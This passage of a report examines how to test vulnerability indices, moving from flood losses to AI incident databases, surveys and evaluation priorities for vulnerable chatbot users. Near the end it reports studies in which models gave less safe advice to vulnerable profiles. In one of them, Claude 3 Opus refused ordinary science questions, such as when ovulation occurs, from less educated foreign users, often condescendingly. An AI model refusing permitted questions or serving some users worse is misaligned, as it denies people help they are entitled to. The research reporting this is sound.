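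An index of vulnerability, in the sense used so far, shouldn't be expected to predict where floods will occur, so the second question is the fairer test. Blando compared provinces hit by the same flood, adjusted their losses for rainfall, runoff, buildings, population and income, and ranked the provinces by the losses that remained. The index's rank correlation with this ranking was 0.08, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

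When Blando reweighted the same components using past losses, the index's correlation with losses in later floods averaged 0.42, compared with 0.03 for the published version. Equal weights and principal component analysis, which don't use loss data, both did worse than the published version. The published index predicts losses poorly partly because 19 of its 49 components are national figures, identical for every province. The rest mostly reflect economic development, which had little to do with which provinces lost more.

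The index did no better across 1,142 areas of Europe, and reweighting it helped less. The loss records are also incomplete. The register had an entry for less than a quarter of the cases in which satellites detected floodwater in a province. The test covered only economic loss relative to the size of the local economy, so it doesn't show whether the index could predict deaths, displacement or slow recovery.

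*Using Disaster Outcomes to Validate Components of Social Vulnerability to Floods* (Tellman, Schank and colleagues, 2020) also found, across 11,629 inland floods in the United States, that models designed for a specific hazard and outcome predicted deaths and damage better than general indices such as SoVI. It used stream gauges to control for flood intensity. General indices did better in an earlier test in the southeastern states. *Validating Resilience in the Context of Natural Disasters* (2016) compared five indices of vulnerability or resilience with county records, and Rufat and colleagues list both SoVI and the CDC's index as significant predictors of property loss in that work. Counties are much larger than the tracts in the Sandy test, and the 2016 study and the Sandy test measured property loss differently, so their results could both be right.

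### What a new index should have to show

The makers of a new index should name the outcome it is meant to predict before they look at the results, and that outcome should match the decision the index will inform. For example, a city needs to predict damaged homes to decide where to send building inspectors, and slow recovery to decide where to keep a relief office open. Australian practitioners interviewed for *A qualitative study on utilization of vulnerability assessment tool* likewise wanted a heatwave index, above all, to predict deaths and illness realistically.

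The index should also have to predict losses better than a simple alternative. Blando's comparison with a random draw and a public hazard map was more informative than a test of whether the index was related to losses at all. For voice-clone fraud, the alternative could be just two figures, each person's savings and their bank's refund rate. If those predict the next year's losses as well as the full index does, a regulator should use them instead.

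Unreported losses can distort these tests just as they distort weights fitted by regression. An index's makers could check for this by interviewing a random sample of people, including those who never filed a claim, and comparing their losses with the official figures.

An index that predicts one kind of harm well may not predict another. The CDC's index has predicted harm better when it depends on how people cope over months than when it depends on whether they are in a storm's path. Wrongly stopping a disability benefit is more like the first case, because much of the damage comes while the person waits for an appeal. A scam call is more like the second, because the person can lose the money within an hour.

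## Testing an AI vulnerability index against recorded incidents

Researchers can test a flood index by comparing its scores with federal aid records for every census tract. The nearest equivalent for AI harms is a handful of public databases compiled mainly from news reports. These databases are good evidence that a harm has happened but weak evidence of who suffers it most often, so a test against them could easily reject a sound index or accept a poor one.

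### What the databases record about the people harmed

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on people who send in articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and found that 123 named contributors had made 84% of the 5,866 submissions. The interests of these few people affect what the database contains. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found seven incidents about police use of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, and warned that the apparent focus on policing may come from a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

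Each entry in the AI Incident Database names the alleged harmed parties, but the labels are not standardized. The *Adolescent girls* and *Women and girls* pages both list the fake nude images of students at Westfield High School in New Jersey. The *teenage girls* page lists a different case, in which a judge found that Instagram had contributed to a British girl's death. An analyst who searches only one label will therefore miss cases, and adding up the entries under each label will count Westfield twice.

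The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor. It uses a language model to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, and general stories about a problem can be recorded as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. When they searched for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025. Three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

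The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds new classifications to incidents from the AIID, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The tracker's June 2026 export, which Giudici and colleagues analyzed, has 1,498 incidents, with fields for the alleged harmed parties and the number of people affected. It also includes severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. Psychological harm is not one of the ten, so chatbot dependence does not clearly fit any category.

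An entry in these databases can represent one person or many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many victims each AIID entry represented. For 21 entries on deepfake investment scams in 2025, the estimates totaled between 23 and 970,166 victims.

News reports also seldom include the details needed to test vulnerability. A story about the second widow would probably mention her age and how much she lost. It would be less likely to mention her bank's refund policy, and it would almost certainly not include how she was managing a year later.

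### Who appears most often

Richards and colleagues sorted the harmed parties in 962 AIID incidents into eight groups. The public appeared in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. They define the public as people harmed during ordinary activities they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital. The groups overlap, so a child harmed by an AI system at school counts as vulnerable because of age and as a member of the public because children have to go to school.

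These are percentages of incidents, so an error that harms one pedestrian counts as much as one that harms ten thousand benefit claimants. They also don't account for the size of each group. Almost everyone is a member of the public, so 39% could be high or low for that group.

AI Harmonics, by Vei and colleagues, uses expert annotations of incidents from another collection, AIAAIC, made in March and April 2024. For harms to human rights and civil liberties, the experts named vulnerable groups 40 times and users 39 times. For physical harms, they named vulnerable groups 22 times and users 14 times. For loss of autonomy, they named users most often, at 29 times, followed by artists and other content creators at 15. They hardly ever named investors. These figures count annotations rather than incidents, so a case that three experts reviewed may count three times.

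In both datasets, therefore, vulnerable people are among those harmed most often. This somewhat supports the idea that AI harms fall unevenly, but both datasets rely on public reports and so could share the same distortions.

The characteristics most often linked to recorded harms have varied over time and between studies. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 30% of the unevenly distributed harms in the AIID were uneven by race and 19% by sex. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, examined 551 incidents from the AIID and 575 from AIAAIC, all collected by mid-2023. They linked almost half of those they analyzed to diversity and inclusion, mostly through discrimination by race, gender or age.

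*Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) used a language model to read 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The model identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. The rise of deepfakes, which often target politicians and teenagers, and the change in method may each explain part of the difference from the older studies. Even a perfectly accurate model can only find identities that reporters chose to mention, and a story about a scam victim is more likely to include her age than her social class.

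### What "three times" can mean

Bogucka and colleagues found that harm was amplified up to three times for adolescent girls, lower-class people of color and upper-class political elites. An index that only adds up its indicators misses this kind of interaction.

The importance of a threefold difference depends on the baseline. In an invented example, fake nude images harm 10 per 100,000 men each year, 20 per 100,000 women, 20 per 100,000 adolescent boys and 60 per 100,000 adolescent girls.

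| Baseline for adolescent girls | Expected rate per 100,000 | Actual rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The rate for men | 10 | 6 |
| The rate for women or for boys | 20 | 3 |
| The rate for men, plus the extra risk for women and the extra risk for boys | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 2 |
| The rate for men, doubled for sex and doubled again for age | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 | 1.5 |

The choice between these baselines is partly theoretical. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) criticizes audits of language models that report a combination of traits whenever it fares worse than each trait alone, the baseline in the second row. It argues for the sum of the separate effects, the baseline in the third row, because the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". It tests for such effects in models' responses to 10,000 invented Indian personas, so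 it measures treatment by a model rather than real-world harm.

An analyst with nothing but incident records can't calculate any of the four rows, because they all need population figures. The usual substitute is to compare the number of girls among the victims with the number expected if age and sex were unrelated:

Expected girls = adolescent victims × female victims / all victims

In a population of a million, half of them female and a tenth of them adolescents, the invented rates produce 175 victims: 45 men, 90 women, 10 boys and 30 girls. If age and sex were independent among victims, the expected number of girls would be 40 × 120 / 175, or about 27. The actual number, 30, is only 1.1 times that, although a girl's risk is three times a boy's.

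The figure from Bogucka and colleagues describes documented incidents, so a school can't use it as a girl's risk of harm. Estimating that risk would also require the number of girls exposed and the number of unrecorded cases. In deciding whether to act, the school would learn more from the rate itself, 60 per 100,000 in this example, than from any multiple.

Testing an index against these records could mislead. For example, a vulnerability index should probably give a low score to a senator who has money, lawyers and a press office. But a deepfake of a senator is much more likely to make the news than one of a shop assistant, and senators are also more exposed to deepfakes because recordings of politicians are easy to find. If the index's makers adjusted the weights until senators scored high, the index would match the database better but identify vulnerable people less well.

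### Why counts are not rates

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities:

Recorded harms = exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded

Only the middle quantity reflects vulnerability as defined here. Suppose groups X and Y each have 1,000 people and the same exposure to an AI system.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 40 | 10 |
| Share that the database records | 5% | 50% |
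| Recorded harms | 2 | 5 |

X suffers four times as many harms as Y, but a harm to someone in Y is ten times as likely to be recorded in the database. The database therefore contains more harms to Y, and an index that correctly rates X as more vulnerable will fail a test against it. A recording gap like this one puts the groups in the wrong order whenever it is larger than the gap in harm.

A tenfold gap can build up from smaller differences at each filter between a harm and its entry in a database. Mengesha and colleagues list six of these filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it on to someone who reports it. The report then has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If 60% of the harms that reach each filter get through, the database ends up with 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, of all harms. If 90% do, it ends up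 with 53%.

Whether a harm passes these filters depends partly on how vulnerable the person is. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced, vocal people who speak English, and to miss slow or diffuse harm to marginalized people in places with few institutional records. Someone who has no lawyer and speaks little English is less able to overturn a wrong decision and less likely to get a journalist interested in it. Circumstances that should raise a person's vulnerability score therefore also lower the chance that the harm appears in the test data. This bias can reverse the relationship between the index and the records, whereas random errors would only weaken it.

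Incidents involving children show how recording affects which harms seem most common. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 of them, including 1,143 from the OECD monitor but only 47 from the AIID. Sexualization was the most frequent specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use and none for desensitization. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualization is a larger problem than compulsive use. A fake nude image can lead to a police report, while compulsive use rarely produces a separate incident.

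An analyst who knew the share of harms recorded for each group could correct the counts by dividing by that share. For group X, two recorded harms divided by 5% gives an estimate of 40. But with so few records, the estimate depends heavily on chance. Three records would give an estimate of 60, and there is a 13% chance that the database would include none of group X's 40 harms, giving an estimate of zero.

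Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases went unrecorded by comparing two lists. If one list has 60 cases, another has 80 and 40 are on both, then the second list includes two thirds of the cases on the first. If it also includes two thirds of all cases, there were 120 in total. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor both rely on the news, so their overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate would be too low. The method could not account for cases that no news outlet covered.

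Exposure is often as hard to establish as recording. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether wrongful arrests based on facial recognition were becoming more common. Most years had fewer than ten documented cases. Seven US federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but state and local police make most searches, and nobody keeps a full count of those. Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether the rate of harm had risen or fallen.

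Changes over time are somewhat safer to interpret than levels. If the share of harms recorded stays the same, it cancels out when an analyst compares one year with the next. Suppose records capture 5% of harms to group X and 50% of harms to group Y. If harms to X double from 40 to 80 while those to Y stay at 10, the expected records rise from 2 to 4 for X and stay at 5 for Y. The trends are correct, although Y still has more recorded harms than X. Analysts could therefore test whether an index predicts which group's harms will grow. The test would be unreliable if journalists suddenly became interested in one of the groups, because the share of its harms recorded would change.

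### When the outcome repeats the index

Testing whether an index predicts which incidents carry a "vulnerable" tag can partly compare the index with itself. Richards and colleagues define a vulnerable individual as someone harmed because of a protected characteristic, and their examples include older people targeted by scammers. This definition is reasonable for describing incidents, but many indices use the same characteristics as indicators.

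Suppose 1% of people in every age group lose money to scam calls. In a town with 1,000 older residents and 3,000 younger ones, 10 older people and 30 younger people become victims. If a researcher tags all the older victims as vulnerable and none of the younger ones, an index based only on age will predict the tag perfectly, even though age has no effect on who loses money. The test would also count a poor 40-year-old who lost everything as not vulnerable.

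The scam index by Mitra and colleagues has a related problem, because its scores include past losses to scams. Researchers can fix both problems by choosing an outcome that anyone could measure without knowing who the victim was, such as the share of savings lost or the number of weeks without a benefit payment. They should also hide the index scores from the people who measure the outcome, because an interviewer who knows that someone scored high may ask more questions and find more harm.

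### Complaints, appeals and surveys

Fraud complaints are far more numerous than database entries. Mengesha and colleagues report that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of them (6%) mentioned AI, but the share that involved AI is probably higher because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used it.

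Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organization. If that rate still holds, there are about 21 victims for each complaint. But a single average is not enough to compare age groups, because they may complain at different rates. Suppose a complaint center receives 1,000 complaints from people over 65 and 1,000 from people under 30. If 8% of the older victims complain and 3% of the younger ones do, there were 12,500 older victims and more than 33,000 younger ones. An index that correctly put younger people at higher risk would look wrong when compared with the equal complaint counts.

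When a benefit appeal succeeds, an official has confirmed the error. But appealing takes the same resources that protect people from lasting harm. Suppose software wrongly stops 100 people's benefits in each of two districts. In the district with a legal aid office, 40 people appeal and 30 win. In the district without one, five appeal and four win. Counting successful appeals would make the software seem far more harmful in the district with legal aid. The success rates, 75% and 80%, are also a poor guide because they cover only the people who managed to appeal.

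An agency could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of all its decisions, including those that nobody challenged. Such a review might have found the errors in Arkansas's home care software without a lawsuit.

Victim surveys reach people who never complained or appealed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms so common that case reports add little, or too private for anyone to report. Surveys also record how many people were asked, which complaint data don't. They can still miss people without a fixed address, people who don't speak the interviewer's language and people too ashamed to admit falling for a scam.

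Surveys need large samples when the harm is rare. If 1% of people with low scores and 2% of people with high scores lose money to a scam each year, researchers need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A national survey of 5,000 adults would be just large enough if it split respondents into two halves by score, but too small to compare ten score bands or individual states.

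### Mandatory reports and company figures

Reports that companies must file by law avoid some of the selection bias in news coverage. The best US example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's collection of crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which caused property damage rather than injuries. They estimated that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes therefore nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

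No other AI harm has records this good. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. However, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, and the authorities that receive the reports have no mandate to combine or publish them. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a few leading developers and only catastrophic or security-related events. None of these laws is likely to give researchers usable data on the second widow's loss or a wrongly stopped benefit.

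Even the crash data would test only part of a vulnerability index. They could show whether pedestrians in some districts suffer more injuries per mile of automated driving, but researchers would have to follow the injured people for months to learn whether savings or access to care affected the outcome.

AI companies have the best records of how people use their products. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 850 million in December 2025, so that would be about 1.3 million people a week. By comparison, they found 12 entries in the AIID for all of 2025 on US chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

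OpenAI's figure measures distress among users, not harm from the chatbot. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues combined the figure with OpenAI's data on how often its models gave undesired responses and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed the same way.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
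| US conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of undesired responses rose. Mengesha and colleagues give this combination a probability of only 59% because many of the inputs are approximate. The estimates also count undesired responses rather than injuries.

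The main limitation of OpenAI's 0.15% figure for testing a vulnerability index is that it averages over all users, so it can't show whether lonely people or teenagers fare worse. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI companions and 12% said they used them for emotional support. The survey helps measure teenagers' exposure, but there is no matching figure for harm to them. OpenAI could publish separate figures by age band or region without identifying anyone. Outside researchers would need to check those figures, since the company chooses what counts as a sign of distress and has a commercial interest in a low number.

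The most useful evidence would come from combining a company's usage records with a survey. Volunteers could share their hours of use and answer questions about their sleep, friendships and mood every few months. Researchers could then see whether people with high vulnerability scores did worse than others after similar amounts of use. Volunteers may differ from other users, so researchers would need to check the results against a random sample.

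### How to run a fair test

A fair test starts with a precise question. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. For voice-clone fraud, the question could be "Among adults who receive a scam call from someone posing as a relative, how many lose more than a tenth of their savings in a calendar year?" This covers all such calls, whether or not the voice was cloned. It counts only people who received a call, so the result measures vulnerability separately from exposure.

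The index's makers should publish the formula, the weights and everyone's predicted risk band before the year begins, with names removed. They should also state in advance which outcome they will measure and what result would count as success, to avoid a dispute like the one over the Hurricane Sandy test. If they change the formula during the year, the revised index needs a new test.

Researchers then need a known denominator, which incident databases can't provide. They could draw 20,000 adults at random and ask them every three months whether they had received such a call and what happened. Frequent interviews help because people forget calls that cost them nothing. Suppose 1,000 people receive a call during the year and 100 of them lose more than a tenth of their savings. Banks could confirm the losses with those customers' permission.

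If the makers fitted the weights to past losses, they must test the index on people and events not used in the fitting. For AI, data from a later year provide the hardest test, since scammers will probably have better tools by then. Holding back some regions as well would show whether the index works where banks follow different rules. Researchers who use incident reports should first merge reports of the same incident. If one article about Westfield is in the fitting data and another is in the test data, the index will seem to predict a case that was used to fit it.

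The index should also have to outperform income alone. Income is easy to measure and will be hard to beat in this test. People with low incomes usually have small savings, so a theft of the same amount takes a larger share of what they have. Suppose a regulator can offer extra protection to 200 of the 1,000 people who receive calls.

| How the regulator chooses 200 people | Victims among them, out of 100 |
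|---|---|
| At random | 20 |
| Lowest incomes | 34 |
| Highest index scores | 37 |

The index looks slightly better than income, but the difference could easily be luck. Suppose 12 victims are only on the index's list and nine are only on the income list. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about two thirds of the time. The regulator should use income, which costs less. If the index had found 55 victims, 30 of whom the income list missed, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and the extra cost might be worthwhile.

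The same survey can measure reporting bias. Researchers would ask each victim whether they complained to the police, the bank or a government agency, and whether a journalist covered the case. If 5% of victims with limited English complained and 50% of other victims did, analysts could use those shares to correct the larger complaint datasets. They would need to update the correction regularly, because a new complaints website or a well-publicized case could change how often victims complain.

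Incident databases would still be useful for setting a minimum for the amount of harm and can reveal kinds of harm that the index's makers didn't think of. If the AIID contains several serious cases from a group with very low vulnerability scores, someone should read the reports to find out why. The reason might be heavy news coverage, as with politicians, or an indicator missing from the index.

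Automated benefit decisions would be a good place to start, because a benefits agency already has a list of everyone whose case its software decided. The agency could take a random sample of decisions from two years earlier and have caseworkers redo them without seeing the software's answer. For each error, researchers would record how many weeks passed before someone corrected it, and whether people with high vulnerability scores waited longer. The decisions need to be old because an agency that finds a current error has to fix it at once, so nobody could observe how long the person would have waited. Some of the errors will never have been corrected, and the agency would owe those people back payments.

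## Using vulnerability to set evaluation priorities

Developers have to decide now which groups to test their systems on, although no one has yet validated an index of vulnerability to AI. Many AI *evaluations*, tests of how well or safely a system behaves, produce one average score for all users, which is a poor guide when a small group suffers most of the harm.

### How an average hides harm

Suppose a chatbot has 950,000 users, and 50,000 of them are highly vulnerable to bad health advice.

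| Users | Number | Chance of serious harm in a year | Expected harms | Share of all harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 900,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 15% |
| Highly vulnerable | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 85% |

A test that covers only typical users can find at most 15% of the harm. The average across all users, about 6 harms per 100,000, doesn't show that some users face a risk 16 times as high.

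A random sample of users can miss serious harms. If researchers followed 10,000 random users for a year, there would be a 54% chance that none of them would come to serious harm. If they followed 10,000 highly vulnerable users instead, they would expect ten cases.

An update can also make most people safer while increasing total harm. If it halves the risk for typical users and raises the risk for highly vulnerable users by 20%, 95% of users benefit, but the expected number of harms rises from 59 to 64.5.

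### A rule for choosing what to test

The harm that one kind of failure does to a group in a year is:

Harm = people × exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the number of relevant conversations per person, the failure rate is the share of those conversations in which the system answers badly, and severity is the average harm per bad answer. Vulnerability, as defined here, affects severity. If a chatbot wrongly tells both widows that banks always refund scam victims, only the second is likely to lose money by relying on that answer. The failure rate can also differ between groups if the system gives some people worse answers.

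If testing and the fixes that follow remove a share of the harm, the amount they prevent is:

Priority = people × exposure × failure rate × severity × share removed

The figures below are invented. Severity is in days of illness per bad answer.

| Group | People | Conversations per person | Failure rate | Severity | Share removed | Days of illness prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 900,000 | 2 | 1% | 0.01 | 50% | 90 |
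| People recovering from an eating disorder | 20,000 | 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 60% | 1,200 |
| People taking several medicines | 30,000 | 5 | 4% | 1 | 10% | 600 |

The developer should first test advice for people recovering from an eating disorder, because testing can prevent the most harm in that group. Healthy adults get the most bad answers (18,000), and people taking several medicines suffer the most harm (6,000 days), but testing does less for people on several medicines if the chatbot often doesn't know what they take.

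When tests differ in cost, the developer should divide each test's priority by its cost. If the eating disorder test cost three times as much as the medicines test, the medicines test would come first. The developer should also recalculate the priorities after each round, since the easiest fixes usually come early.

The share of failures that a fix would remove is probably the hardest figure to estimate. A developer could estimate it by fixing a small batch of failures, testing again with new questions, and counting how many similar failures remain.

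### The same advice for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. The researchers put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying who was asking. Health care and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, and the researchers kept 72 profiles. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with and without a profile.

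| Subject | Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the ratings fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points, from about "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". One question was how to lose weight without a gym. The answer included advice to weigh oneself once or twice a week and eat a bit less, which is reasonable for most people but could trigger a relapse in this client, a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer mentioned eating disorders only at the end.

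A second example is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides, which Kempermann and colleagues consider damaging because his debt costs over 20% a year and savings earn about 4%. But the next step in the answer is to pay off expensive debt. At those rates, each month of delay would cost him about $47.

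Part of the gap may also come from the instructions to o3. They allowed it to rate an answer one point lower than the scoring rules suggested if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the user had low vulnerability. Even if o3 had always subtracted that point, a drop of 0.8 to 1.2 points would remain. The instructions could explain the entire rise for clients with low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against those of human experts.

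They also tested whether users could close the gap by describing themselves. When the question included five relevant facts, such as income, debt and health, the gap for highly vulnerable clients shrank to between 0.7 and 0.9 points for finance and between 1.3 and 1.4 for health. Most people won't volunteer that much, so evaluators still need to see a user's full profile when rating answers.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same approach to real users. The study collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers in 5,657 health conversations, both with and without access to what the user had revealed in earlier chats. The study counted a rating of 3 or below as high-risk.

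| Country | High-risk without the user's history | High-risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29% | 44% |
| Brazil | 26% | 43% |
| Nigeria | 38% | 52% |
| Pakistan | 37% | 51% |

About one in four conversations that looked low-risk were rated high-risk once the judge knew the user's history. Ratings changed most for conversations about fitness and lifestyle, which went from among the safest to among the riskiest, with 55% to 68% rated high-risk. A developer that chose its tests by average risk would probably have tested fitness last.

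The volunteers were paid crowdworkers, and the study measured ratings rather than injuries. Its rating scale also came from Kempermann and colleagues, so any bias in the scale could carry over. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in most of the high-risk cases they examined, the user had already told ChatGPT about the relevant condition. That suggests a large share of this harm is removable, which raises its priority under the rule.

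Newer models were mostly no safer. When the user's history was left out, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though it fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, so the share could rise because people had longer conversations with newer models, even if each answer was just as safe.

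### The same question from different people

The failure rate can also depend on who is asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each question came after a short biography of the person asking, which varied their education, English proficiency and country. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly in one of these experiments.

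| Model | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus did far worse for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Llama 3 did almost as badly for the more educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so education and country alone can't explain its drop. It scored slightly higher with six other biographies, all of highly educated people, than with no biography, so something else in these four may have lowered its scores.

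Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. For example, it declined to tell a Russian villager when ovulation occurs, although it answered the same question for others. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

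All three models are more than two years old, and the 2026 follow-ups use different designs and mostly open-weight models, so they don't show whether the leading closed models still have this gap. The closest follow-up on weak English, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 writing requests of varying fluency. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with answers that were 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Going from the worst to the best level on one aspect would add at most about 0.4 points. One of the aspects is how fully the writer develops an idea, so some of the weaker answers may reflect vaguer requests.

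### What system cards test

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. One of Anthropic's recent cards has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. For its basic self-harm test, Anthropic wrote single messages that were clearly concerning, harmless (such as a question about suicide prevention research) or ambiguous. Testing all three kinds shows whether a model that protects people in crisis also turns away people with legitimate questions.

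Newer models aren't always safer for these users. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. For the later Claude Opus 5, it reported that user wellbeing and child safety results were comparable to those of Opus 4.8. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticized Anthropic for giving the regressions little prominence under a reassuring headline. It also noted comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

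Anthropic largely dealt with the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 problems by changing the system prompt, the instructions that its claude.ai app gives the model. Other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their users may not get that protection. Common Sense Media (2026), an advocacy group that reviews technology for families, notes that some of those products may be for younger users.

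Common Sense Media also ran its own tests of Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. It compared free and paid accounts and turned the memory feature on and off. When testers signaled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and maintained that response even when they pushed back or changed the subject. Unlike a set of single messages, tests like these cover the whole product, including its memory and account settings.

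Tests organized by topic can still miss ordinary questions from vulnerable people. The 17-year-old's weight-loss question doesn't mention a disorder, so it might never appear in a test of disordered eating. A developer could add a few hundred everyday questions, rate each answer for several user profiles, and publish the score for the worst-served group beside the average.

### Whether simulated users are realistic

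Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question. They also acknowledge that the biographies they used, most of which a language model wrote, may be caricatures. The less educated American, for instance, writes about "fishin' in the creek" and whittling wood.

The way a test signals a user's identity can change its result. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with six ways of signaling a user's age, gender or race, including names, direct statements and past conversations. The choice of signal could change which groups seemed to be treated differently, and direct statements produced stronger bias than subtler signals. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that stating that the user was Black raised refusals in two small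 open models, while writing the request in African American English reduced them to almost none.

Simulating someone who struggles to read is even harder. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) warns that when a language model plays a person who can't read a chart, the model's mistakes may be too coherent to resemble a real person's. A chatbot that does well in tests with simulated users might therefore still fail people who struggle to read.

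This objection is much stronger against Poole-Dayan and colleagues' design than against Kempermann and colleagues' first experiment. The models in that experiment never saw the profiles, so an unnatural biography couldn't have distorted their answers, though an unrealistic profile could still have distorted the rating. Memory features have also made a stored biography less artificial than it was in 2024. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to memory significantly changed 11 of 15 models' performance on tests of emotional understanding.

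*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) recommends keeping the request identical across user profiles and using signals that would realistically appear in a person's chat history. Developers can use simulated users to find failures quickly, then estimate how often those failures occur from conversations that real users have agreed to share. Evaluations should also cover harms to people who aren't users. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data from Nigeria, 11% of women's conversations about health concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. An evaluation that profiles only the mother, for example, would miss a danger to her baby.

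### Too many subgroups to test

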